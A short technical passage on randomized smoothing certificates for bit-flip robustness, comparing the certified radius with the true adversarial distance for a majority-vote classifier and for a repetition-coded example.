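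For majority, the certificate falls far short of the true distance. On the median 10,001-bit input, an adversary needs 34 flips to change the answer, but with 100,000 copies no flip rate certifies more than one flip. The worst-case classifier in the proof depends only on the k attacked bits, whereas majority gives all bits equal weight. Counting the votes in the input gives the exact distance.

Smoothing does better on well-separated data. In the earlier example, the input was 1,000 copies of the label, each wrong with probability 10%. At a flip rate of 40%, all 100,000 noisy versions of a typical input get the same classification, which certifies the prediction against about 90 flips. This is nearly three times √n but well below the 400 flips an adversary needs.
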